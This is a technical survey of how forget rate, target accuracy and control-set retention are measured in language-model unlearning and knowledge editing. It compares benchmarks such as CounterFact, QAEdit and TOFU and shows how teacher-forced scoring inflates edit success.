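# Measuring forget rate and control-set retention in unlearning and knowledge editing of language models

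## Edits, unlearning and the three numbers

Knowledge editing and machine unlearning change what a language model can answer after its training has finished. A knowledge edit replaces one stored fact with another, for instance when a country gets a new head of state. Unlearning removes information, such as a private person's address, the text of a copyrighted novel, or laboratory knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Retraining the model on corrected data would do either job but is too expensive to repeat for every request, so researchers alter the finished model and then test it with questions. They judge the result mainly by three numbers. Target accuracy is the share of questions about the targeted fact or material that the altered model answers correctly. The forget rate is the share of the model's earlier correct answers to those questions that it has lost. Control accuracy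 is the share of correct answers to questions that the change should not have affected.

### How a language model answers a factual question

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of them, to make the training text more probable. The model picks up facts this way because text about a subject keeps mentioning the same things about it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, use the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a GPT model completes with "Seattle". They write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. The prompt contains the subject and relation, and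 the model supplies the object. In most of this literature, saying that a model knows a fact means only that it produces the right object when prompted.

Meng and colleagues also looked for where the model recalls facts. They ran each of 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, in three ways: normally, with noise on the tokens of the subject's name (which usually makes the answer wrong), and with the same noise but one internal state restored to its clean value. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the model's feed-forward modules, which process each token separately, contributed up to 6.6 points, while attention, which moves information between tokens, contributed 1.6. Meng and colleagues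 hypothesized that the middle feed-forward layers perform a kind of lookup, taking in an encoding of the subject and producing its properties.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared several model families and found that in the Qwen models factual associations are located more in attention than in the feed-forward modules. If retrieval is redundant, as *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports, a change may block one route to a fact and leave another open, so the model may fail a question in one wording and still answer it in another.

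### Replacing a fact and removing one

*Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) defined the editing task. An edit specifies an input, the answer the model currently gives, and the answer it should give instead, while every other prediction should stay the same. In the paper's example, a model gives "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. After the edit, it answers "Windhoek" to both the original question and a rewording of it, and its answers to other questions don't change. Whoever makes an edit therefore knows exactly which answer would count as success.

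Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, divide the training data into a forget set and a retain set, and define the aim of unlearning as making the model behave like one trained on the retain set alone. According to *KUDA* (2026), editing redirects a question to a given new answer, whereas unlearning removes the link to the old answer without replacing it. An edit also usually concerns one isolated triple, while a forget set may hold whole paragraphs that do not break down into triples. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, distinguish unlearning from pruning, which removes parameters to shrink a model without selecting any knowledge, and from ordinary fine-tuning, which can suppress a behaviour but often damages unrelated abilities.

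*The Erasure Illusion* (2025) distinguishes two aims of unlearning. One is to undo the effect of particular data, as in a privacy request. The other is to erase the knowledge itself, wherever it came from, as when the knowledge is dangerous. These aims require different results when the same fact also occurs elsewhere in the training corpus. A model that never saw the forget set would still answer correctly, so a correct answer after unlearning is acceptable under the first aim but a failure under the second.

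Some researchers do not accept a firm line between editing and unlearning. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) treats unlearning as a specialised branch of knowledge editing, and *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) criticises studying the two separately. Researchers have also used editing methods to unlearn. In *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), the edits redirected the model towards a dummy, incorrect or evasive response. A model that confidently gives a wrong answer has stopped giving the old one, but whether that counts as forgetting depends on the aim and the score used.

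Five methods recur in this field. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from Meng and colleagues, writes one new fact into the weights of a single middle layer with a small change calculated to disturb the layer's other contents as little as possible. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) followed it with MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) brought gradient ascent to language models. Gradient ascent reverses the direction of training on the forget set, so each step makes that text less probable. Negative preference optimization (NPO), from Zhang and colleagues, treats the answers in the forget set as responses to avoid, and pushes less against an answer as it becomes less probable. Representation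 misdirection for unlearning (RMU), as described in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), pushes the model's internal representation of forget-set text towards a random vector and holds the representation of retain-set text in place.

Gradient ascent also shows why one number is not enough to judge whether a method worked. When Zhang and colleagues used it alone on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 fictitious authors, the model's general performance quickly dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish. Such a model answers no target question correctly, so counting only lost answers gives it a perfect score, as it would a model that replies "I don't know" to every question. Measuring only retention is also not enough, because an unmodified model keeps all its control answers without forgetting anything.

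### The before-and-after table

All the definitions come from asking the model each question before and after the change and marking both answers right or wrong. This sorts the questions into four groups. The counts here are invented for an example of unlearning with 200 target questions and 400 control questions.

| Questions | a: right before, right after | b: right before, wrong after | c: wrong before, right after | d: wrong before, wrong after | Total |
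|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 24 | 136 | 4 | 36 | 200 |
| Control | 288 | 32 | 16 | 64 | 400 |

In these letters the definitions are:

- Target accuracy = (a + c) / (a + b + c + d), on the target questions, where "right" means the old answer. For a knowledge edit, the numerator is instead the number of target questions that the model answers with the new answer.
- Forget rate = b / (a + b), on the target questions.
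- Control accuracy = (a + c) / (a + b + c + d), on the control questions.
- Retention = a / (a + b), on the control questions.

Retention is a stricter measure than control accuracy on the same questions. Like the forget rate, it includes only questions the model answered correctly before the change, but it counts those the model still answers correctly, while the forget rate counts those it no longer does.

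Before unlearning, the model answered 160 of the 200 target questions correctly, for a target accuracy of 80%. Afterwards it answers 28 correctly, or 14%. These include 24 of the original 160 and four that it got wrong before. The model now gets the other 136 of the original 160 wrong, so the forget rate is 136/160, or 85%. The forget rate leaves out the four new correct answers because they have no bearing on what the model forgot.

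The difference matters more on the control questions. Control accuracy falls from 320/400 (80%) to 304/400 (76%), but this four-point drop understates the damage. The model lost 32 of the 320 answers it used to get right, so retention is 90%. In the accuracy figure, half of that loss is offset by 16 other questions that the model newly answered correctly. Those gains may be lucky guesses, or cases where the model was close to evenly split between two answers and switched to the other one, and they don't help a user who relied on one of the 32 lost answers.

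The two accuracies alone do not determine retention. If the model had also answered all 304 of its later correct questions correctly before, it kept 304 of its 320 original correct answers, or 95%. If those 304 include all 80 questions it had originally got wrong, it kept only 224 of the 320, or 70%. Finding the actual retention within that range requires question-by-question records.

Papers often report results as the two accuracies. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote 4,157 four-option questions on knowledge close to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They then used Contrastive Unlearn Tuning, a method related to RMU, to unlearn such material from Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biosecurity questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on the control, a broad test of academic knowledge called MMLU, fell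 from 58.5% to 57.0%. By the same arithmetic, the forget rate was at least 55% and retention was at most 97%, but the two pairs of accuracies do not determine either rate exactly. The result is strong for any rates within these bounds.

The score after a change has to be compared with the score before it. Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to make 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and the edited model got 26.6% of unrelated questions right. The unedited model got 27.0%, so the edits barely changed its accuracy on these questions. When they applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, accuracy fell to 0.9%. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) makes the same point about the forget set, where a final score of 0.2 is excellent if the model started at 0.9 but mediocre if it started at 0.4.

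That paper's remedy is to divide the drop in score by the starting score. De Cao and colleagues do the same with overall test accuracy and call the result performance deterioration. This corrects for the starting point, but not for gains that offset losses. On the invented target questions it gives (80 − 14)/80, or 82.5%, close to the forget rate of 85%. On the controls it gives (80 − 76)/80, or 5%, although the model lost 10% of its correct answers. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) instead measures forgetting only on questions that the model answered correctly before unlearning, the same questions that form the denominator of the forget rate. The original model therefore scores 100%.

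The stricter rates have a weakness too, because some of the answers that were right before were lucky guesses. A slight disturbance of the model can flip these answers, which raises the forget rate and lowers retention even though no knowledge was lost. Such flips will be most common where guessing is easy.

### The same words for different quantities

None of these terms has a fixed meaning across papers, and the meaning determines whether a high or low value is good. Target accuracy is the clearest example. Researchers count the new answer after an edit and want a figure near 100%, but after unlearning they count the old answer and want a low figure. On its own, "target accuracy of 97%" could mean a near-perfect edit or an unlearning method that did almost nothing.

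The names that papers give their own scores vary even more, as three papers from 2026 show. *ZeroUnlearn* presents a method for unlearning from few examples. *GONE* covers unlearning facts that are connected to other facts. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*, by Liu, Lin and colleagues, is about choosing the data to forget. Two of the three papers use ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1, based on the longest series of words that both contain in the same order.

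| Work | Its term | What the term measures | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues (ROME) | efficacy | share of edits after which the new answer is the most probable one | higher |
| *ZeroUnlearn* | efficacy | average probability of the old answer | lower |
| *GONE* | unlearning efficacy | one minus ROUGE-L recall on the forget set | higher |
| Liu and colleagues | forget rate | mean ROUGE-L overlap with reference answers on target questions | lower |
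| Zhang and colleagues | forget quality | closeness to a model retrained without the forget set | higher |
| *Learning What to Forget* | forget quality | fractional fall in the worst-case score on the forget set | higher |

The "forget rate" of Liu and colleagues is the entry most likely to mislead, because a lower score means more forgetting, whereas a forget rate defined as the share of lost answers rises with forgetting. In one of their experiments, on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2, choosing the forget data at random gave a forget rate of 0.569, and their own search method gave 0.272. The second result is better, but a reader who took the figures as shares of forgotten questions would rank it worse. The score is only roughly a measure of overlap with the model's old answers, because the pretrained backbone model generated the reference answers.

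Terms for what the model keeps also vary. The "retain accuracy" of De Cao and colleagues measures how often the edited model repeats the original model's predictions, including the wrong ones. They argue that people who have analysed and tested a model in production need all its behaviour to stay the same. By that standard, the 16 new correct answers in the invented example count as damage. If each question has one right answer, retain accuracy there is at most (288 + 64)/400, or 88%, and it is lower if some of the 64 wrong answers changed to different wrong answers.

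"Forgetting" can also refer to the loss of earlier edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) measures, among other things, how many earlier edits a model loses as later ones are added, so less forgetting is better. It finds that ROME loses almost three times as many as MEMIT. Zhang and colleagues use "reference model" for the model before unlearning, though many writers would take it to mean a model trained without the forget set.

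### The choices behind a score

Even with agreed formulas, most of a measurement is still undecided, because the counts in the table depend on the researchers' choices, including which questions to ask. For an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball, Meng and colleagues suggest asking which sport Kobe Bryant plays. This control is close enough to the target to show whether the model now answers "baseball" for everyone. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) uses 1,273 biosecurity questions as the target set and part of MMLU as the control set, so most of its controls are much further from the target.

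Researchers must also choose how to ask the question. They can repeat the wording used for the edit, rephrase it, offer four options or let the model write freely, and a model may pass in one form and fail in another. Then they must decide what counts as an answer. Li and colleagues use the highest-scoring letter from A to D. One of the measures Jang and colleagues use is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when given the true preceding text at each step, which is called teacher forcing. A model can do well on that measure and still never produce the whole passage unaided, because an early mistake would change the text its later predictions depend on.

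The score also needs a baseline. The forget rate and retention compare the changed model with the same model before the change. Jang and colleagues call a passage forgotten once the model does no better on it than it does on average on text it never saw in training, while the definition in Zhang and colleagues implies a comparison with a model retrained without the forget set. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) brought 16 evaluations from three leading unlearning benchmarks into one software framework and report no consensus in the field on which evaluations are best.

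## Measuring target accuracy after a knowledge edit

Every knowledge edit specifies the answer that the model should give afterwards. Target accuracy is how often the edited model gives that answer when asked the question again. Researchers have counted this in several ways, and the choice can affect the score more than the editing method does. On one large set of edits, average accuracy was 96% with the usual way of counting and 39% with a more realistic one.

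### The first measures

De Cao and colleagues defined the task in 2021 and proposed four measures for it. Success rate is the share of edited questions to which the model gives the new answer, and equivalence accuracy is the same share for rewordings of those questions. The other two, retain accuracy and performance deterioration, concern what the edit should leave unchanged.

Their success rate counts whole answers, taking the model's most probable output as its prediction. For open questions, which have too many possible outputs to list, they approximated the most probable one with beam search, which builds several candidate answers in parallel, one token at a time, and keeps the most probable. The model receives no part of the correct answer during this process.

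Meng and colleagues tested their editing method, ROME, on two question sets. The first, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), came from earlier editing work. They used 10,000 of its records, each with a fact to insert, a rewording of that fact and an unrelated fact. On GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer the most probable one in 99.8% of edits and ordinary fine-tuning did so in 99.6%, so zsRE barely distinguished the two methods. The unedited model scored 22.2%, which means it already gave more than a fifth of the answers to be inserted.

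Meng and colleagues therefore built a harder set, CounterFact, from 21,919 false statements, such as the claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. Earlier research had found that standard tests made editing look too easy, because they often asked for an answer that the model already considered likely. The false answers in CounterFact start out with low probabilities compared with the true ones. Writing P(new) and P(old) for the probabilities that the edited model gives to the false and the true answer, the scores are:

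- Efficacy score = the share of edits for which P(new) > P(old).
- Efficacy magnitude = the average of P(new) − P(old).
- Edit score = 3 / (1/E + 1/R + 1/N), the harmonic mean of three shares. E is the efficacy score, R is the same share on reworded prompts, and N is the share of prompts about neighbouring subjects on which the old answer stays ahead.

Before any edit, GPT-2 XL has an efficacy score of 22.2% and a magnitude of −4.8 percentage points. ROME raises these to 100.0% and +97.9 points.

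The harmonic mean stays low if any one of its parts is low. Fine-tuning GPT-J gave an efficacy score of 100.0% and 96.6% on reworded prompts, but only 10.3% on neighbouring subjects. The ordinary average of these is 69.0%, while the edit score, their harmonic mean, is 25.5%. This is a sensible penalty for a method that spreads the new answer to neighbouring subjects, but the edit score alone doesn't show whether the edit itself failed.

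### Success without the new answer

The efficacy score compares two answers and ignores all the others. Suppose a researcher edits a model to place the Space Needle in Paris, and then looks at the probabilities of the next word after "The Space Needle is in downtown". These figures are invented:

| Next word | Before the edit | After a weak edit | After a strong edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
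| Paris | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Bellevue | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| All other words together | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

Both edits count as successes because "Paris" is more probable than "Seattle" after each one. But the weak edit has damaged the old fact without installing the new one. After this edit, a model that always picks the most probable word outputs "Bellevue", and one that samples from its probabilities outputs "Paris" 6% of the time.

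The efficacy magnitude does separate the two cases, at 0.02 and 0.88. It can also separate real edits that have equal efficacy scores. On GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found a score of 99.1% for both constrained fine-tuning and MEND, which trains a second network to turn the gradient for one example into a weight change. The magnitude was 91.5 points for constrained fine-tuning and 70.9 for MEND.

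The magnitude is still an average, so 70.9 points could mean that all edits have a gap of about that size, or that most are nearly perfect and a minority are close to a tie. When the answer is one token, a gap above 0.5 guarantees that the new answer is the most probable one, because P(new) must then exceed one half. The share of edits with a gap above 0.5 would be more informative than the share above zero.

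### Teacher forcing, step by step

Teacher forcing supplies the correct preceding tokens at every step. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as widely adopted in editing research.

Suppose the question is "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" and the target answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". For simplicity, we assume that each word is one token and that the edit has only half worked.

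1. The model sees the question and predicts "Albert". The evaluator marks this wrong, because the first word should be "Wilhelm".
2. The evaluator discards "Albert" and adds "Wilhelm" to the question. The model now predicts "Conrad", which is right.
3. The evaluator adds "Conrad". The model predicts "Röntgen", which is also right.

The model scores two out of three, or 67%. If it had generated the answer freely, it would have continued from "Albert", perhaps with "Einstein", and the whole answer would have been wrong.

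For an answer with tokens y₁ to yₘ, the two ways of scoring differ in one place:

- Teacher-forced accuracy = the share of positions t at which the model's most probable token, given the question and the correct tokens y₁ … yₜ₋₁, is yₜ.
- Free-running accuracy = the same share when the model instead sees the tokens that it has itself produced so far.

If the model gets every token right under teacher forcing, the supplied text matches its own predictions at every step, so it would write the same answer unaided from the same prompt under greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token). Teacher forcing therefore inflates a score only through partly correct answers, by giving credit for tokens after the first mistake. A model could average 67% without getting a single answer completely right, though an average of 100% can't be inflated in this way.

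This credit can be large, because the early words of a name often give away the rest. After "Massachusetts", a model is likely to predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 control questions from zsRE. Its free answers disagreed with the reference answers on 67% of them. On those questions it still predicted 37.6% of the answer tokens correctly under teacher forcing, though it never got all the tokens of an answer right. The figure was 40.6% on the questions where its free answers agreed with the reference. The gap is small partly because the model words its correct answers differently from the reference, for instance "MIT" for the full name. The teacher-forced score therefore hardly distinguished facts the model knew from facts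 it didn't on these questions.

### From 96% to 39%

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether edited models give their new answers in ordinary question answering. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three public collections: Natural Questions (real Google searches), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (short factual questions from OpenAI). They edited Llama-2-7B-chat, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B using only the questions each model had got wrong, between 10,213 and 12,715 per model. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model.

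The six methods were MEND, MEMIT, a corrected version of ROME, FT-M, GRACE and WISE. FT-M fine-tunes the model on the tokens of the new answer. GRACE and WISE leave the original weights unchanged and store the edits in a separate memory, which the model uses when an input appears to match an edit. MEND does not work with Llama-3-8B, so there were 17 combinations of method and model.

Yang and colleagues scored every combination under two protocols that differ in four respects:

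| Choice | Usual editing protocol | Question-answering protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Input | the bare question used for the edit | the question after a short task instruction |
| Decoding | teacher forcing | the model continues from its own words |
| Truncation | output cut at the length of the target answer | output ends at a full stop, line break or end-of-text marker |
| Scoring | share of matching tokens | a second model, GPT-4o-mini, marks the answer right or wrong |

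On QAEdit, average success on the edited questions was 95.6% under the usual protocol and 38.9% under the question-answering protocol. (The 38.5% in the paper's abstract is the average for Llama-2-7B-chat alone.) Success also fell on older question sets, from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. QAEdit's questions were somewhat harder, but most of the drop came from the change in protocol.

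The fall also varied widely between methods. On Llama-3-8B, ROME fell from 98.7% to 69.1%, while GRACE, which was slightly ahead on the usual score, fell from 99.9% to 1.8%.

To find the cause, Yang and colleagues changed the four choices separately, testing five of the methods on Llama-3-8B with 3,000 QAEdit questions. Their results also form a sequence in which each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. All figures are percentages, and averages are across the five methods.

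| Protocol | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing protocol | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 | 97.1 |
| + task instruction | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 | 80.5 |
| + no teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 | 61.3 |
| + right-or-wrong judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 | 54.5 |
| + natural stopping | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 34.4 |

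Teacher forcing and truncation each account for about 20 points here, which fits the paper's conclusion that these two cause the most overestimation. Their shares change if the task instruction is left out, so no single figure describes how much teacher forcing inflates edit scores. With the bare question, the average falls from 97.1% to 93.1% when teacher forcing is removed, then to 90.6% with the judge, and then to 29.8% once the model has to stop by itself. Removing teacher forcing lowers the average by only four points in this sequence, as one would expect when nearly all answers are completely right, while making the model stop by itself lowers it by 61.

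Adding the task instruction to the prompt lowers the score when the evaluator reads only the first few words, because the prompt no longer matches the one used for the edit. But it raises the score when the evaluator reads the whole output, because the instruction helps the model to stop. FT-M, for example, scores 20.2% on whole outputs with the bare question and 52.8% with the instruction.

Yang and colleagues give examples of errors that were hidden by cutting the output to the target's length. One edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then repeated the name. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The usual protocol would have kept only the correct "April 1st". A likely reason for these errors is that the edits make the words of the answer more probable without teaching the model to stop after them.

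Some of the fall also reflects a strict marking rule, which requires the judging model to mark a repeated answer as incorrect even if every repetition is right. Such an answer still gives the reader the correct fact, although few people would want a product that answers this way. The 54.5% in the fourth row is a fairer estimate of how often the new fact comes out first than the 34.4% in the last row.

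All these figures were measured after a single edit. Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 successive edits to the same model and asked all the questions at the end. Average success on QAEdit was about 9% under the question-answering protocol. FT-M averaged 40.5%, and the other methods averaged about 3%. The average under the usual protocol was also low, at about 38%, but FT-M on Llama-3-8B still scored 92.5% under that protocol, against 22.9% in question answering.

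A smaller experiment with MEMIT shows how the loss builds up. The researchers split 100 edits into five batches of 20 and retested the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch scored high initially, but its scores fell sharply as more edits followed, and later batches started with lower scores. MEMIT did best when it made all its edits in one batch, but neither MEMIT nor FT-M reached 30% on Llama-3-8B after 1,000 edits at any batch size tested.

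### Answers that were right before the edit

A high score after an edit means less if the model already gave the new answer. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024), Huang, Chen and colleagues tested the unedited Llama-2-7B on three older question sets. It scored 47.4% on a set of recent Wikidata facts, 37.5% on zsRE and 61.4% on WikiBio, a set of biographical statements. After editing with FT-L, a constrained form of fine-tuning, the Wikidata score was 56.3%, only about nine points higher than before the edit.

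Huang and colleagues built a replacement, HalluEditBench, from verified errors. They collected 143,557 facts from Wikidata in 26 topics, dropped those with more than one right answer, and turned the rest into questions. For each of three models, they kept the 12,619 to 14,366 questions it answered wrongly and sampled about 2,000 of them for the tests. Each model therefore scores zero before editing. FT-M had reached nearly 100% on all three older sets, but on the verified errors it scored about 60% with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and MEMIT's scores fell similarly.

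The head start cannot explain FT-M's fall. To reach 100%, FT-M must have corrected every question the model had got wrong, so removing the questions the model had already got right would have left its score at 100%. Either the new questions are harder to edit, or the two tests elicit and score answers differently. The head start matters most for weak methods such as FT-L, whose scores come largely from answers that were right before editing.

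Some of the head start may not come from knowledge. Gu and colleagues tested an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on zsRE and got 45.7% with teacher forcing, but 18.1% when the model's own answer had to match the reference exactly. Exact matching can reject correct synonyms, and a judging model put the figure at 34.0%. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) scored an unedited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against the false new answers in its edit sets. The model got 33.1% on zsRE and 20.0% on MQuAKE, a set designed for questions that combine several facts. A teacher-forced score of 30% after an edit could therefore be no improvement.

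Results on HalluEditBench and QAEdit also differ on which methods work. GRACE had the highest success rate of the seven methods that Huang and colleagues compared on HalluEditBench, but its rate was close to zero in Yang and colleagues' question-answering test on QAEdit. Huang and colleagues measured success with the same questions they had used to find the errors. On other forms of question, GRACE did worse than the unedited model. This is consistent with the QAEdit experiments, where GRACE was sensitive to changes in the prompt.

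### Free generation in recent papers

Several papers from 2026 report scores under free generation, either alongside teacher forcing or instead of it. Jung and colleagues present GLIME, a method for long series of edits, and report both scores for every method. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026), which presents another editing method, uses teacher forcing for its main results and adds a free-generation test on 500 CounterFact questions. All of these comparisons include AlphaEdit, a method that restricts weight changes to directions that should not disturb existing knowledge. The figures are percentages.

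| Work | Model and question set | Method | Teacher forcing | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, zsRE | AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 |
| Jung and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MQuAKE | AlphaEdit | 91.2 | 60.4 |
| Jung and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MQuAKE | GLIME | 93.7 | 83.0 |
| Jung and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MQuAKE | AlphaEdit | 98.6 | 20.1 |
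| Jung and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MQuAKE | GLIME | 95.8 | 77.2 |
| Jeong and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CounterFact | AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 66.6 |
| Jeong and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CounterFact | KLOD | 99.7 | 99.6 |

AlphaEdit's score drops by 14 to 79 points, depending on the model, the questions and the test, so no fixed correction would convert an old teacher-forced score into an estimate of accuracy under free generation.

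These drops also reflect changes other than the removal of teacher forcing. For free generation, Jung and colleagues put the prompt into a question-and-answer format with the model's chat template, and they accept any output of up to 16 tokens that contains the answer. The new format makes the test harder, but accepting the answer anywhere in the output makes it easier. With FT-L on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the score even rises from 5.7% to 14.0%.

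The test by Jeong and colleagues has a different limitation, because only 40 of its 3,000 CounterFact answers (1.3%) have more than one token, compared with 77.1% on zsRE. A single-token answer has no earlier tokens to supply, so teacher forcing gives almost no advantage on this test. The near-identical scores for KLOD are therefore no evidence that teacher forcing would be harmless on longer answers. AlphaEdit's loss of 14 points must have another cause, probably extra text after a correct first word, since the free-generation test requires an exact match with everything the model writes before the first full stop or line break.

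Two other papers drop teacher forcing but keep an output length that depends on the target answer. *HoReN* (2026), which presents a method for large numbers of successive edits, lets the model continue from its own output, stops it at the length of the target and counts the share of matching tokens, so the truncation problem remains. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses generated text so that the same test works for models that fill in masked words in any order and models that write from left to right. It generates as many tokens as the longer of the old and new answers and searches the text for both answers. An edit after which the model outputs "Bellevue" would fail this test but pass under the efficacy score.

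### The case for keeping teacher-forced scores

Teacher forcing takes less compute than free generation. The evaluator already has the whole answer, so one pass through the model gives the predictions for every position. Free generation needs another step for each token, and grading open answers may require a second model. The difference is considerable when a researcher tests thousands of edits at many stages of a long series.

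The other argument for reporting a teacher-forced score is that it allows comparison with earlier work, which makes it a good check that a reimplementation behaves like the original. In the QAEdit study, Yang and colleagues first obtained about 96% under the usual protocol, so readers can rule out a bad implementation of the methods.

Teacher-forced accuracy is much less reliable for choosing between methods. Gu and colleagues found that their three methods ranked in the same order under teacher forcing and free generation, but the gaps between them changed. RLEdit, which treats editing as a reinforcement learning problem, was less than three points behind AlphaEdit under teacher forcing and more than 25 behind when a model judged the outputs. Jung and colleagues found that the order reversed on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where AlphaEdit leads GLIME by three points under teacher forcing but trails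 it by 57 in free generation. GRACE and ROME also switch order between the two settings in the QAEdit study. A table with only teacher-forced scores can therefore rank methods wrongly, even if it is comparable with earlier papers.

A stricter version of this check would keep most of the saving. For zsRE answers with several tokens, Jeong and colleagues also report how often KLOD gets every token right under teacher forcing, which is 99.6% on both of their models. This number gives no credit for partly right answers, and a completely correct answer under teacher forcing is also what greedy decoding would write from the same prompt. Adding a full stop or an end-of-text marker to the target answer would also test whether the model stops. The prompt would still need a separate test, because adding a task instruction lowered GRACE's score from 99.8% to 41.2% even with teacher forcing.

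## Measuring the forget rate after unlearning

Unlike a knowledge edit, an unlearning request specifies only what the model should forget, so researchers have to decide which answers may replace it. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked several unlearned versions of Llama-2-7B-chat how an invented author called Hsiao Yun-Hwa identifies in terms of gender. The training data described her as part of the LGBTQ+ community, and one version still gave this answer. Another wrote that she "identifies as a female", a third wrote that it was not clear, and a fourth kept repeating a sentence about how uncommon the name is.

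The forget rate counts lost answers, so it treats the false statement, the repeated sentence and the non-committal reply alike. But a false statement could harm a real person as much as the true one, and the repeated sentence suggests that the model has lost more than one fact. The non-committal reply is the most useful of the three, but a model can learn to reply "I don't know" while the fact stays in its weights. A stricter standard is that the model should reply as if it had never seen the material. Testing this requires a reference model trained in the same way but without the forget set.

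### Comparison with a model that never learned the facts

Because retraining a large model takes so much compute, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, invented the data to be forgotten. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 on all 4,000. The models could have learned about these authors only from this fine-tuning, so fine-tuning another copy without the forget set produces a reference model with little compute. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 questions). *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning algorithms.

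One of the questions asks which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. The answer in the training data is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". TOFU has three scores for such a question q with answer a:

- Answer probability = P(a | q)^(1/|a|), where |a| is the number of tokens in the answer. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a long answer doesn't score lower just for being long.
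- ROUGE-L recall = the length of the longest shared series of words, divided by the number of words in a.
- Truth ratio = the average of P(w | q)^(1/|w|) over five wrong answers w, divided by P(r | q)^(1/|r|), where r is a reworded version of the correct answer.

ROUGE is a poor measure of whether a model has forgotten a fact. If the model answers that Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of romance, it matches eight of the ten words in the reference answer and scores 0.8, even though the genre is wrong. The unmodified Llama-2-7B, which had never seen any of the authors, scored 0.36 on the TOFU questions, against 0.98 after fine-tuning. A forget-set score near zero is therefore lower than a model that never learned the facts would get. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) found that, on the two larger forget sets, the methods it compared with its own had ROUGE scores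 far below the reference model's, and takes this as a sign that most of their answers were nonsense.

Answer probability can mislead in both directions. It may fall sharply while the old answer remains the most probable, so the model still gives it. It may also stay the same while the model starts writing something else, which Maini and colleagues call an illusion of forgetting.

The truth ratio asks whether the model still prefers the truth to similar falsehoods. The wrong answers keep the sentence pattern and change the fact, for instance from historical fiction to romance. The correct answer is reworded because fine-tuning makes the exact training sentence unusually probable. These figures are invented:

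| Model | Correct answer, reworded | Wrong answers, average | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Unlearned too far | 0.02 | 0.10 | 5.00 |
| Broken | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.00 |

A low ratio shows that the model still retains the fact, and a ratio near 1 shows no preference between true and false answers. In the third row, the model consistently avoids the true answer, which it could not do without retaining some trace of the fact.

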